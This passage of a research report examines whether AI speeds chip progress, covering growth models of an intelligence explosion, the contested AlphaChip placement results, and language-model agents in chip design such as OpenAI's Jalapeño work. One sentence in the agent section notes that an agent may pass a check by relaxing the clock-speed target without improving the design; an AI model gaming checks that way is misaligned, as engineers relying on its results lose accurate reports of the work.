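The two histories could also lead to different futures. The table starts from the case with a β of 0.1 and a θ of 0.27 (0.274 before rounding). It assumes that new design tools raise β permanently, that the change gives no immediate boost, and that effort keeps growing at 6.7% a year.

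| Years after the change | Doubling time if β rises to 0.2 | Doubling time if β rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 13 months |
| 20 | 16 months | 7 months |
| 30 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Long run | 11.5 months | Infinite computing power after 39 years |

Raising β to 0.2 eventually cuts the doubling time to about a year, but after two decades the curve is only two thirds of the way there. The gap closes at the rate (1−β)n, or 5.4% a year, because growth in human effort determines how fast the curve adjusts. A β of 0.3 is larger than θ, so growth never settles at a steady rate. During the first decade, though, the two curves would be easy to confuse.

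*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reaches a similar result with a model in which research uses capital, such as computers, and labour. A larger role for capital permanently raises the growth rate, because faster growth funds more investment but does not make the labour force grow faster.

A new tool might instead double k, so that every engineer gets twice as much done but β stays at 0.1. The doubling time then drops at once to 12 months and gradually rises again, to 17 months after ten years and 20 after twenty. Growth returns to its old rate, but computing power ends up about 50 times higher than it would otherwise have been, a lead of more than eleven years' progress. The curve has not bent by the strict definition, though anyone living through those two decades would probably say that it had.

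### What if computers replaced all the human effort?

Setting β to 1 removes human effort from the equation. Growth then accelerates without limit if θ is below 1, as it is in every fit to the record with a past β below 1. The past strength of the feedback still affects how soon growth runs away.

| β in the past | θ that fits the record | Time to infinity after full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
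| 0.1 | 0.27 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 36 years |

This is the algebraic form of the strong and weak readings of the old argument. Replacing the remaining people with computers would change little for decades if computers already supplied nearly all of the useful input, but it would change things drastically if they had supplied very little.

Yudkowsky made the same point in words, arguing that any regular difficulty curve harsh enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers made slower progress than they did. The equation supports his argument if past feedback was weak. With a β of 0 and a θ of 1, effort growing at 6.7% a year would have doubled computing power only about every ten years.

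*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses this test as a single number, r, which is the number of times chip technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If machines do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. The paper uses data on computing per dollar to estimate an r of about 5, close to the ratio of 34.7 to 6.7 in the illustration.

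That figure counts every research input, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. Davidson and colleagues double this because better chips also allow more capable AI models, then lower the result to about 4 because researchers find the easy improvements first. They estimate a chance of about 65% that AI research on chips would accelerate by itself if regulation and other human obstacles did not hold it back. They describe the work as a rough research note.

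Other values are possible. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, lists parameters for hardware research that imply an r of about 1.8. It lets the counterpart of θ range from 0.01 to 1. It also assumes sharply falling returns to spending, with a doubling of investment raising the growth rate by only about 10%. One reason for low returns is that researchers working in parallel duplicate work and must wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this kind of objection to the conventional method of inferring an explosion from past growth rates.

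### A curve that looks exponential until late

Full replacement on a single day is artificial. Moravec's third case describes a gradual handover, in which computers and people contribute side by side. The growth rate is 1 + V, where 1 is the people's contribution and V is the computers'. The effective β is V/(1+V), the computers' share of the total, so it rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as V grows, with no change to the equation.

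If people alone would double computing power every two years, Moravec's solution gives this timetable:

| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Current doubling time | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.0 months | 20 years |
| 1% | 23.8 months | 13 years |
| 10% | 21.8 months | 7 years |
| 50% | 16 months | 3.2 years |
| 100% | 12 months | 2 years |
| 1,000% | 2.2 months | 3 months |

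Thirteen years before the end, the feedback shortens the doubling time by about a week, which is undetectable because real figures fluctuate by far more. Even when computers contribute 10%, the doubling time is only two months shorter than normal. The curve clearly departs from an exponential only when computers contribute about as much as people, and by then the end is one original doubling time away.

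This model therefore predicts decades of steady growth before a runaway. An ordinary exponential also predicts steady growth, so such growth can't distinguish the two. The share of useful research that computers do would be a better guide, but a chart of transistor counts does not show it.

The dates in the table depend on Moravec's assumptions that progress gets no harder and that human effort is constant. Effort on chips rose 18-fold, so the first assumption can't be right for Moore's law unless most of the additional effort was wasted. The additive assumption is also generous, because it treats computers and people as interchangeable, so enough computing can make up for having no people at all.

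### Limits and delays

None of the three men needed to believe in infinite computing power, and a model can be useful up to the point where it fails. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold with the present kind of chip, and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use to erase a bit. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, a 100-fold gain would take about 13 years and a million-fold gain about 40.

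Physical limits therefore apply to steady exponential growth as well as runaway growth. They restrict how high the curve can go, but not how fast it gets there. If each doubling took half as long as the last, starting from 18 months, all 20 doublings would fit into three years. But near the limit, each improvement becomes much harder to find, so θ can't stay constant. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the equivalent point that r must eventually fall below 1.

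Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises a difficulty that applies however high the ceiling is. Differential equations like Moravec's let every tiny improvement speed up the next one immediately, but a better chip helps its designers only after it has been designed, manufactured and installed. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements, each of finite size, can happen before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements become.

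Ord applies this to the idea of designers who run on their own chips, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled in 1985. Growth reaches infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory. If that were the minimum time for each doubling, the doublings in Yudkowsky's sequence would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months, and then 3 months each. Growth would then be exponential again, at 16-fold a year, so the curve could bend upward a lot without reaching infinity.

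### Inputs that cannot replace one another

The most important objection for chips is to the form of the equation. It multiplies powers of H and S, which implies that enough computing power can always make up for too little of something else. That isn't true of some inputs, such as factory trials of a new transistor.

Suppose each improvement needs a year of computing followed by a year of factory trials. If computers become S times as fast, each improvement takes 1 + 1/S years, and the effective β is 1/(1+S). It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when computers are ten times as fast, and to 0.01 when they are a hundred times as fast. The pace of progress can never more than double, because the factory trials still take a year. This is the reverse of Moravec's additive case, where β climbs towards 1 as computers improve.

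Both cases could have the same β today, so even a perfect measurement of the present feedback would not be enough to predict what happens next. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could weaken a loop that had been accelerating. They think such changes are likely, and say growth could speed up for a while and then slow down again.

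In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) answer this objection with a model of an economy in which several research fields help one another and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. For chips, the remaining tasks include running wafers through a factory and building the next factory, and software that only designs chips automates neither.

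## Does reinforcement learning place the blocks of a chip better than older software?

The best-known attempt to automate a step of chip design with AI is a Google program for macro placement, the positioning of a chip's large blocks. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in the journal *Nature* in June 2021, and Google named it AlphaChip in 2024. They reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Critics, including some of Google's own researchers, found that simulated annealing gave better layouts with less computing, and that a commercial program did better still.

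### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip lays out circuits using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions, gets a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely.

1. The software divides the chip area into a grid. It also gathers the small logic gates into clusters, so that it has fewer objects to handle. In one small test design, 83,000 gates become 799 clusters.
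2. A neural network chooses a grid cell for the first macro, then one for the second, and so on. Each choice depends on where the earlier macros went.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program arranges the clusters around them. It calculates forces that pull connected objects together and push overlapping ones apart.
4. The software scores the whole layout with a single number, the proxy cost. A lower cost means a higher reward.
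5. Training adjusts the network to favour the choices that led to low costs, and the process starts again with an empty chip.

The proxy cost stands in for measurements that take too long to repeat thousands of times. Engineers judge a finished layout by its power, performance and area, and to measure these they first have to place every gate and draw every wire. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed the formula:

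proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of points that a wire must connect, and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The density term is the average fullness of the most crowded tenth of the grid cells. The congestion term measures the demand for wiring space in the most congested 5% of places. The weights γ and λ set how much crowding counts compared with wirelength. The *Nature* paper gives both as 0.01, but Google engineers advised Cheng and Kahng's team to use 0.5.

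The formula doesn't measure timing, so a layout can have a low proxy cost even if an important signal arrives too late for the next clock tick.

AlphaChip can learn from earlier chips through pre-training, whereas annealing starts each chip from scratch. Google's researchers pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks (here meaning sections of a chip that each contain many macros), then fine-tuned it on each new block. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say that on Ariane, an open-source processor design, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to come close to the result the pre-trained one produced in six.

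### Google's evidence

The *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers. The latest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layouts of all five blocks, but the total lateness of all signals was lower in only two. AlphaChip's layouts used less power in three blocks and less wire in three. Layouts by RePlAce, an academic program from the University of California, San Diego, used less wire than AlphaChip's in three blocks, but their latest signal was later in all five.

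The claim about speed is less precise. Communications of the ACM (2023) quotes the researchers as contrasting their six hours with months of work for the strongest alternative, but elsewhere in their paper they wrote of days or weeks. They did not break this time down or say how many engineers it involved.

Google's use of AlphaChip in its products is stronger evidence than the table. According to Goldie and colleagues, 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 into the v5p a year later, and 25 into Trillium in October 2022. Another seven went into Axion, Google's data-centre processor. Goldie and colleagues also say that AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin in each TPU generation, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust it.

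Google also describes a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1, and the remaining comparisons were ties. AlphaChip most often had the best layout, followed by human experts. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, but Google published only the tally. The sellers' licences forbid public comparisons, so outsiders don't know which programs Google tested or how large the differences were.

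### The dispute inside Google

In a paper called "Stronger Baselines", Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, and several colleagues questioned the comparison with simulated annealing. Their version of annealing could change a layout in two more ways than the version in the *Nature* paper. It also started from a sensible arrangement, such as one with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the chip. They gave it and AlphaChip the same amount of computing.

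Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of the paper's authors, later summarised the results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He says that annealing typically found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time when both minimised the same proxy cost. On 17 public circuits from IBM, AlphaChip did about 20% worse than older methods on estimated wirelength. Markov also says that pre-training made little difference.

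In February 2022 a Google committee refused permission to publish the paper, saying its experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing, and that they still don't know how the critics got their numbers. Both groups had access to Google's code and TPU blocks but reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders can't rerun the experiments to see who was right.

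Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination and under California's whistleblower laws, alleging that he had told the company its public statements about the research were fraudulent. According to a sworn statement filed in the case and cited by Goldie and colleagues, he told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that a judge tentatively refused to dismiss the lawsuit in July 2023. Google and Chatterjee settled in May 2024, so no court decided whether the claims about AlphaChip were accurate.

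### The first outside test and *Nature*'s investigation

Google released code for the method in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results with it. Two parts, one that calculates the proxy cost and one that arranges the clusters, came only in compiled form, so the team worked out how they behaved and wrote open versions.

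Cheng and colleagues also found a step that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. The released code requires a starting location for every component, supplied by a commercial design program, and uses these locations to form the clusters. In their tests on one design, good starting locations improved some results by up to 10%. AlphaChip's developers replied that the network never receives the starting locations and that the step was unimportant.

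In the team's comparison, published in March 2023, Google's code did worse than annealing, human experts and a commercial placement program from Cadence. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the running times that Markov took from this work: about 32 hours for Google's code, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's program.

Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed AlphaChip beat. He also wrote the commentary that introduced the AlphaChip paper in *Nature* in 2021, and in it he urged others to replicate the results. He retracted the commentary in September 2023 because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. That same week, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its editors were investigating the performance claims.

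The investigation ended in Google's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who wrote in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* removed the note that September and published an addendum in which the paper's authors described their use of starting locations. When they repeated the clustering on one TPU block without these locations, the wirelength was slightly shorter, at 5,133 instead of 5,176. A reader commented under *Updates Spark Uproar* that components filled only about 24% of this block, so even a poor method would probably have found a decent layout. One block is not enough to show whether the starting locations helped.

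Google also released a pre-trained AlphaChip network. Communications of the ACM asked the company for results on public test designs but received none. Its article instead includes a comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who averaged wirelength over 18 chips. Google's method needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing needed 17% more. Madden took Google's score from the San Diego team's earlier runs, so the comparison doesn't show how well the released network performs.

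### Markov's critique and the reply

Markov published his critique in November 2024, after a longer version, *The False Dawn* (2023). He objected that the six-hour figure excludes the 48 hours of pre-training and covers only the macros, while RePlAce and commercial programs place every component. He also doubted that the timing gains in the *Nature* paper were real, because the proxy cost ignores timing and timing results vary so much from run to run that a gain on five blocks could easily be luck.

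To explain why Google would put inferior layouts in its own chips, Markov suggested that companies often try out their own tools on parts of a chip that don't limit its speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a research paper. They are right that Google has little reason to accept bad layouts. But its use of AlphaChip shows only that the layouts were good enough to manufacture and, on Google's account, better than its engineers' own, not that the best commercial program of the time would have done worse.

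Markov also accused the *Nature* authors of misreporting and of selecting favourable results. Goldie and colleagues deny this and say that *Nature* examined his concerns and found them without merit. They also object that he presented "Stronger Baselines" as separate evidence without disclosing that he had co-written it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. By 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the magazine, had put an expression of concern at the top of his article. The notice announces an investigation into the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures, but gives no verdict.

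The San Diego experiments matter more to the technical question than Markov's article, which contains no new data. Goldie and colleagues objected to those experiments on several grounds, mainly that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the network. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game.

### The updated assessment

To answer these objections, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025). The table shows the main changes.

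| Google's objection | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained the network from scratch | Also fine-tuned Google's pre-trained network, and pre-trained some of its own |
| Too little computing | 26 processes generating trial layouts, 8 GPUs | 256 processes, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 200 rounds of training | Usually 400 rounds, with repeat runs after failures |
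| Outdated chip technologies | 45 and 12 nanometres | Two 7-nanometre technologies added |
| Rewritten code | Open versions of two compiled parts | Google's own program calculates the proxy cost for every method |

They still used less hardware than the *Nature* paper, which used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. They justify this by citing a 2022 paper in which Google researchers reported that additional processes only make training faster, and they ran the program for longer to compensate. On Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, their runs reached proxy costs of 0.761 with pre-training and 0.772 without, both better than Google's published 0.787, so it is unlikely that they were running AlphaChip badly.

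The main comparison used three open-source processor designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). The team laid out each one in three chip technologies, which gave nine cases. Cadence's software then placed the gates and drew the wires around each set of macros, so the researchers could measure actual wirelength, power and timing.

- Annealing used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, and had a lower proxy cost in six.
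- Cadence's placement program had the shortest wires in eight cases. In the ninth they were 2% longer than annealing's.
- Human experts beat AlphaChip on most final measurements in five of the six cases with the larger designs.
- AlphaChip had better total timing than annealing in six cases according to the text of the paper, though the figures in its main table give five.

The table shows the results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology. Total lateness is the sum of the amounts by which signals arrive late. Lower is better in every column. One GPU counts as ten processors in the CPU-hours.

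| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's program | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | – |

AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing on this design and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's program, whose layout needed 30% less wire. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues list, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. The human expert took less than 12 hours.

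AlphaChip's advantage over annealing in timing may be luck. In the 7-nanometre version of Ariane, total lateness was 141 nanoseconds with annealing and 105 with AlphaChip. But the team also ran annealing on this design from ten random starting points, and the 141 used in the main comparison was the worst result. Five of the others beat AlphaChip, and the average was 94 nanoseconds. AlphaChip's results varied even more, from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, when the team trained it from scratch nine times.

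Although annealing led in the totals, the pre-trained AlphaChip reached a lower proxy cost in all three technologies on MemPool Group, the design with the most gates. AlphaChip had about 90 to 113 hours for each layout, while the team limited annealing to about 12, so annealing might have caught up with more time.

### Did pre-training matter?

Google's complaint about the missing pre-training was justified. The updated figures show that pre-training made a large difference on the bigger designs, contrary to what Markov had said. It lowered AlphaChip's proxy cost by 8% to 15% in the five BlackParrot and MemPool cases where training from scratch also worked. In the remaining MemPool case, training from scratch failed. For the BlackParrot layout in the table above, pre-training cut the wire length from 47.8 metres to 33.2.

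Pre-training helped on BlackParrot, but still not enough to beat annealing, and it helped much less on Ariane. A network trained from scratch reached good Ariane layouts about as quickly as a pre-trained one, so the team did not see the eightfold speedup that Google had reported.

The researchers' own attempts at pre-training went less well. On MemPool Group, training worked with three or four variants of the design but failed with five or seven. They don't know whether more computing would have fixed this. Google's pre-trained network, which had learned from 20 different TPU blocks, did better than any they trained themselves.

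They also tested whether AlphaChip works on larger designs, since its developers had said that Google used it on blocks with more than 500 macros. They joined four copies of Google's Ariane to make a design with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed again, while the pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours, and its layout used 12% less wire.

### Is the proxy cost the real problem?

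AlphaChip and annealing both searched for layouts with a low proxy cost, but Cadence's program did not. Cadence's layouts often had much higher proxy costs than AlphaChip's but shorter wires after routing. This suggests that AlphaChip's difficulty comes partly from minimising the proxy cost, and not only from how well it searches.

Cheng and colleagues checked this with 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wirelength, 0.32 with power, and only 0.09 with total timing. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the proxy cost is not a sound target for chip design.

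Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding in 2023 by pointing out that a weak target can still be useful, as when language models learn by predicting the next word, a task only loosely related to what people want from them. Goldie and colleagues also objected that the San Diego team had looked only at layouts with low proxy costs. This is a fair criticism of both assessments, because a proxy may separate bad layouts from good ones even if it can't rank the good ones. But a program said to beat experts has to choose among good layouts, and there the proxy is little help with timing.

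If the target is the main problem, Google's researchers should be able to fix it by adding a timing estimate or training the network on final measurements. But each trial layout would then take much longer to score.

### What outsiders cannot test

The San Diego team had no access to Google's TPU blocks, the data behind the pre-trained network, or the layouts by Google's engineers. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks than on public designs because it has trained on similar blocks. Markov treats similarity between training and test blocks as a possible flaw in the *Nature* experiments, since a fair test needs unfamiliar designs. The similarity would help Google, because each TPU resembles the last and engineers revise the same block many times before tape-out. AlphaChip could therefore be useful inside Google without being a better method in general.

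The main comparison in the updated assessment also leaves out Google's recommended way of running the program. Since 2021 Google's researchers have preferred to place the small gates with DREAMPlace, a faster relative of RePlAce. Cheng and colleagues excluded this version because they wanted to test the claims in the *Nature* paper, so their results understate what the current software can do. As of November 2025, they knew of no outsiders who had reproduced those claims in a journal or at a conference.

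Other AI placement programs have had similar trouble. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, built a test called ChiPBench from 20 circuits, including general-purpose, graphics and AI processors. They ran six recent AI-based methods through the whole layout process and found the final power, performance and area unsatisfactory. Like the San Diego team, they blame the common practice of judging programs by intermediate scores, which often don't match the final results. They also found that the programs don't account for features that matter in a real chip, such as a regular arrangement of blocks and the path that data takes between them.

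In 2026 Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said that attempts to improve core design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not really worked. His company sells competing software, but it would also profit from a better method.

On public designs, AlphaChip is not better than the best older software, and it costs far more to run. Google may well be right that AlphaChip beats its engineers on TPU blocks, but nobody outside the company can check the evidence.

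### What either result would mean for Moore's law

If Google is right, AlphaChip would save engineers days or weeks on each block and produce a somewhat better layout. However, macro placement is only one step of design, and software could already do it. Cadence's program placed the macros in under two hours in all nine San Diego cases. Most of the time AlphaChip could save is time engineers spend revising layouts by hand, and verification would take as long as before.

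Better placement also improves quality only modestly. In the San Diego tests, Cadence's layouts used between 2% more and 8% less power than AlphaChip's, even where the amount of wire differed greatly. In the earlier study by Kahng, Lee and Li, five years of ordinary improvements to a leading layout tool brought gains of about the same size, and none of these gains would change the transistor count.

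If the critics are right, the result is weak evidence about AI in general, because only one way of applying reinforcement learning lost to older methods, on a task that specialists had worked on for decades. It would also show that more computing did not make up for a weaker method, since Cadence's program did better with about one eight-thousandth as much. In the growth models, this is a difference in k, the quality of the methods, rather than evidence of a high compute exponent.

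Pre-training is the feature of AlphaChip that least fits the claim that AI-driven design only continues earlier automation. If pre-training works as Google says, the program gets better at placing blocks with each chip it finishes, which annealing cannot do. But software already did macro placement, so this would only improve an automated task. A bigger change is more likely in writing RTL code and tracing the causes of failed tests, because people still do much of that work themselves.

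## What do language models and other AI systems now do in chip design?

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI is more of the same input that chip design has had since the 1970s. AlphaChip fits this description fairly well, because software could already place macros. Other AI systems choose settings for layout software, redesign single arithmetic circuits, rewrite RTL code that engineers have already refined, or produce a whole design from a written specification. These systems differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to people.

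### Choosing the settings of layout software

A commercial program for synthesis and layout has hundreds of settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates and how much power the circuit may use to make a signal arrive on time. Thirty settings with five values each allow about 10^21 combinations, and one run on a large block can take a day or more. Engineers used to try a few dozen combinations, guided by experience.

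Synopsys released DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence released Cerebrus in 2021 to search for good settings for chip design tools. Both start many runs at once with different settings, measure the power, performance and area of each result, and use reinforcement learning to choose the next settings. They can also apply what they learned on one design to another. Engineers still write the RTL code, set the targets and decide which result to keep.

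By early 2023 Synopsys counted 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai and cited customers whose productivity had tripled and whose chips used up to 25% less power. These are the seller's figures for its best cases. The memory maker SK hynix gave more informative figures for one of its chips, where DSO.ai reduced the total area of the logic gates by 15% but the area of the whole chip by only 5%. Memories, wiring and connections to the outside take up much of a chip, and they don't shrink along with the gates.

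This use of AI supports premise 3. The older software still does the design work, and the AI runs it more often and more cleverly than an engineer would.

### Adders and multipliers

To add two 64-bit numbers, a circuit has to work out at every position whether a 1 carries over from the positions below. The simplest adder passes the carry along one position at a time, which takes few gates but is slow. Faster adders calculate the carries for groups of positions in parallel and then combine the groups. Extra groups make the circuit faster but larger, and there are far too many possible groupings to try.

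In 2021, Nvidia's researchers presented PrefixRL, a reinforcement-learning program that chooses the groups. Its neural network adds or removes one group at a time. Synthesis software then turns the result into gates and measures its size and delay, and the network gets a reward for any improvement. PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder was as fast as the one from a leading commercial program and took up 25% less area. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits that AI designed this way.

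Training for the 64-bit adder took more than 32,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU needed 256 CPUs because synthesising the circuits took much longer than choosing them. If all the CPUs ran throughout, they used about eight million CPU-hours. Nvidia could justify the expense because it repeats the same small circuits thousands of times on every chip it sells.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is less specialised. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. Google applied it to the RTL code of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, and AlphaEvolve removed some bits that the circuit did not need. The TPU's designers checked the change, and Google planned to include it in a coming TPU. However, Google acknowledged that its synthesis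 software independently found the same saving at a later step, so the finished chip may be no smaller.

PrefixRL can improve only one family of circuits, while AlphaEvolve's method works on any code that a program can test. AlphaEvolve's result on the TPU was small, but engineers could read the change in the language they use.

### How an agent works with design software

An agent is a language model that runs other programs and acts on what they return. In chip design, it typically works as follows.

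1. The agent reads the specification, divides the chip into blocks, and writes RTL code and tests for each block.
2. It runs a simulator, which applies the tests to the code.
3. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and the record of the signals, and looks for the first clock tick at which the design went wrong.
4. It revises the code and runs the simulator again.
5. Once the tests pass, it starts a formal verification program. If the proof fails, the program often returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that causes an error, and the agent uses this as a new test.
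6. It runs synthesis software, which estimates the area, the power and the slowest signal path. If the block misses its targets, the agent changes the RTL code and returns to step 2.

Engineers already used the simulators, provers and synthesis programs in this list. The agent takes over the work between tool runs, such as reading a failed test and deciding what to change.

In September 2026 Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model meant to use Synopsys's software as an expert would. In *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) writes that an engineer will give agents a design goal, and the agents will run the tools, interpret the results, make changes and repeat until they have a checked design for the engineer to review. OpenAI gets a licence for the tools, and the two companies will share the revenue.

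An agent can go wrong in ways that older software did not. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, far less than the signal record of a large chip, so it has to choose what to read. It may satisfy a check without improving the design, for instance by relaxing the target for the clock speed. If it misreads the specification, it may build the same mistake into both the circuit and the tests. Rewriting an existing circuit avoids this last problem, because a formal tool can check the new version against the old one.

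### What AI did in Jalapeño

OpenAI's inference chip Jalapeño is the best-documented case of language models working on a commercial chip. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes how the models improved the blocks that do the chip's calculations. Two Chinese technology sites give the details but disagree about which model OpenAI used when the work began in early 2025. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* names o3-mini, while 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) names GPT-4o, and both models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

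The models tried different logic for the same calculation, let several operations share hardware, and moved the boundaries between pipeline stages. A pipeline splits a calculation into steps of one clock tick each, and registers store the intermediate results between steps. Their position affects the circuit's size and speed. 雷峰网 gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. A chain of 15 additions would be slow, so designers add the products in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and finish after four rounds. The number of bits to store depends on where the registers sit in this sequence.

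| Position of the registers | Values to store | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round of additions | 16 products of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first round | 8 sums of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second round | 4 sums of 18 bits | 72 |
| After the third round | 2 sums of 19 bits | 38 |
| After the fourth round | 1 sum of 20 bits | 20 |

Moving the registers from the top of the table to the middle saves 184 bits of storage for each such circuit. But the multiplication and two rounds of additions must then fit into a single clock tick, or the whole chip has to run more slowly. Synthesis software mostly simplifies the logic between registers and has limited ability to rearrange a pipeline that the RTL code has fixed, so engineers made these decisions by hand.

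A model redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the gate area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%. In August, Shan and colleagues had relayed OpenAI's earlier figures of 8% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix units. The two vector-unit estimates may measure different things, because only the later one is described as gate area. 凤凰网科技 reports that tests on the finished chips confirmed the improvements.

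If a matrix unit is 10% smaller, about 11% more of them fit into the same space, and a 13% reduction makes room for about 15% more. At one doubling every two years, that equals four to five months of progress. This one-time gain applies to two kinds of block, not to the memory or the network that connects them. The changes reduce the number of transistors a calculation needs, so they don't affect Moore's law in the strict sense.

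The claim about Jalapeño's schedule, nine months from initial design to tape-out or about 16 months from the first hiring, is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote in August that AI made the nine months possible by exploring alternative implementations and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. In June it had also credited Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon and close cooperation between OpenAI's hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

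Shan and colleagues take the speed as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention OpenAI's large budget, pragmatic decisions and very strong team. They date the start of design work to mid-2024, about half a year before the earliest use of AI that OpenAI describes. No similar team built the same chip without AI, so nobody can say how many months the models saved.

People decided what kind of chip to build. OpenAI's engineers planned it around how language models move data, and Axios reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specific knowledge. Broadcom also handled the physical implementation and supplied the networking technology, and the manufacturer Celestica developed the boards and racks.

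AI may have contributed more after the chip came back from the factory. Every chip needs kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations, and experts usually spend months tuning them. Within two months, OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped the team get three models with downloadable weights running fast on Jalapeño, none of which were in the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own downloadable model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. These speedups don't apply to the whole model, but they are several times larger than the gain from smaller circuits and didn't require making a new chip.

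### OpenAI's work for AMD

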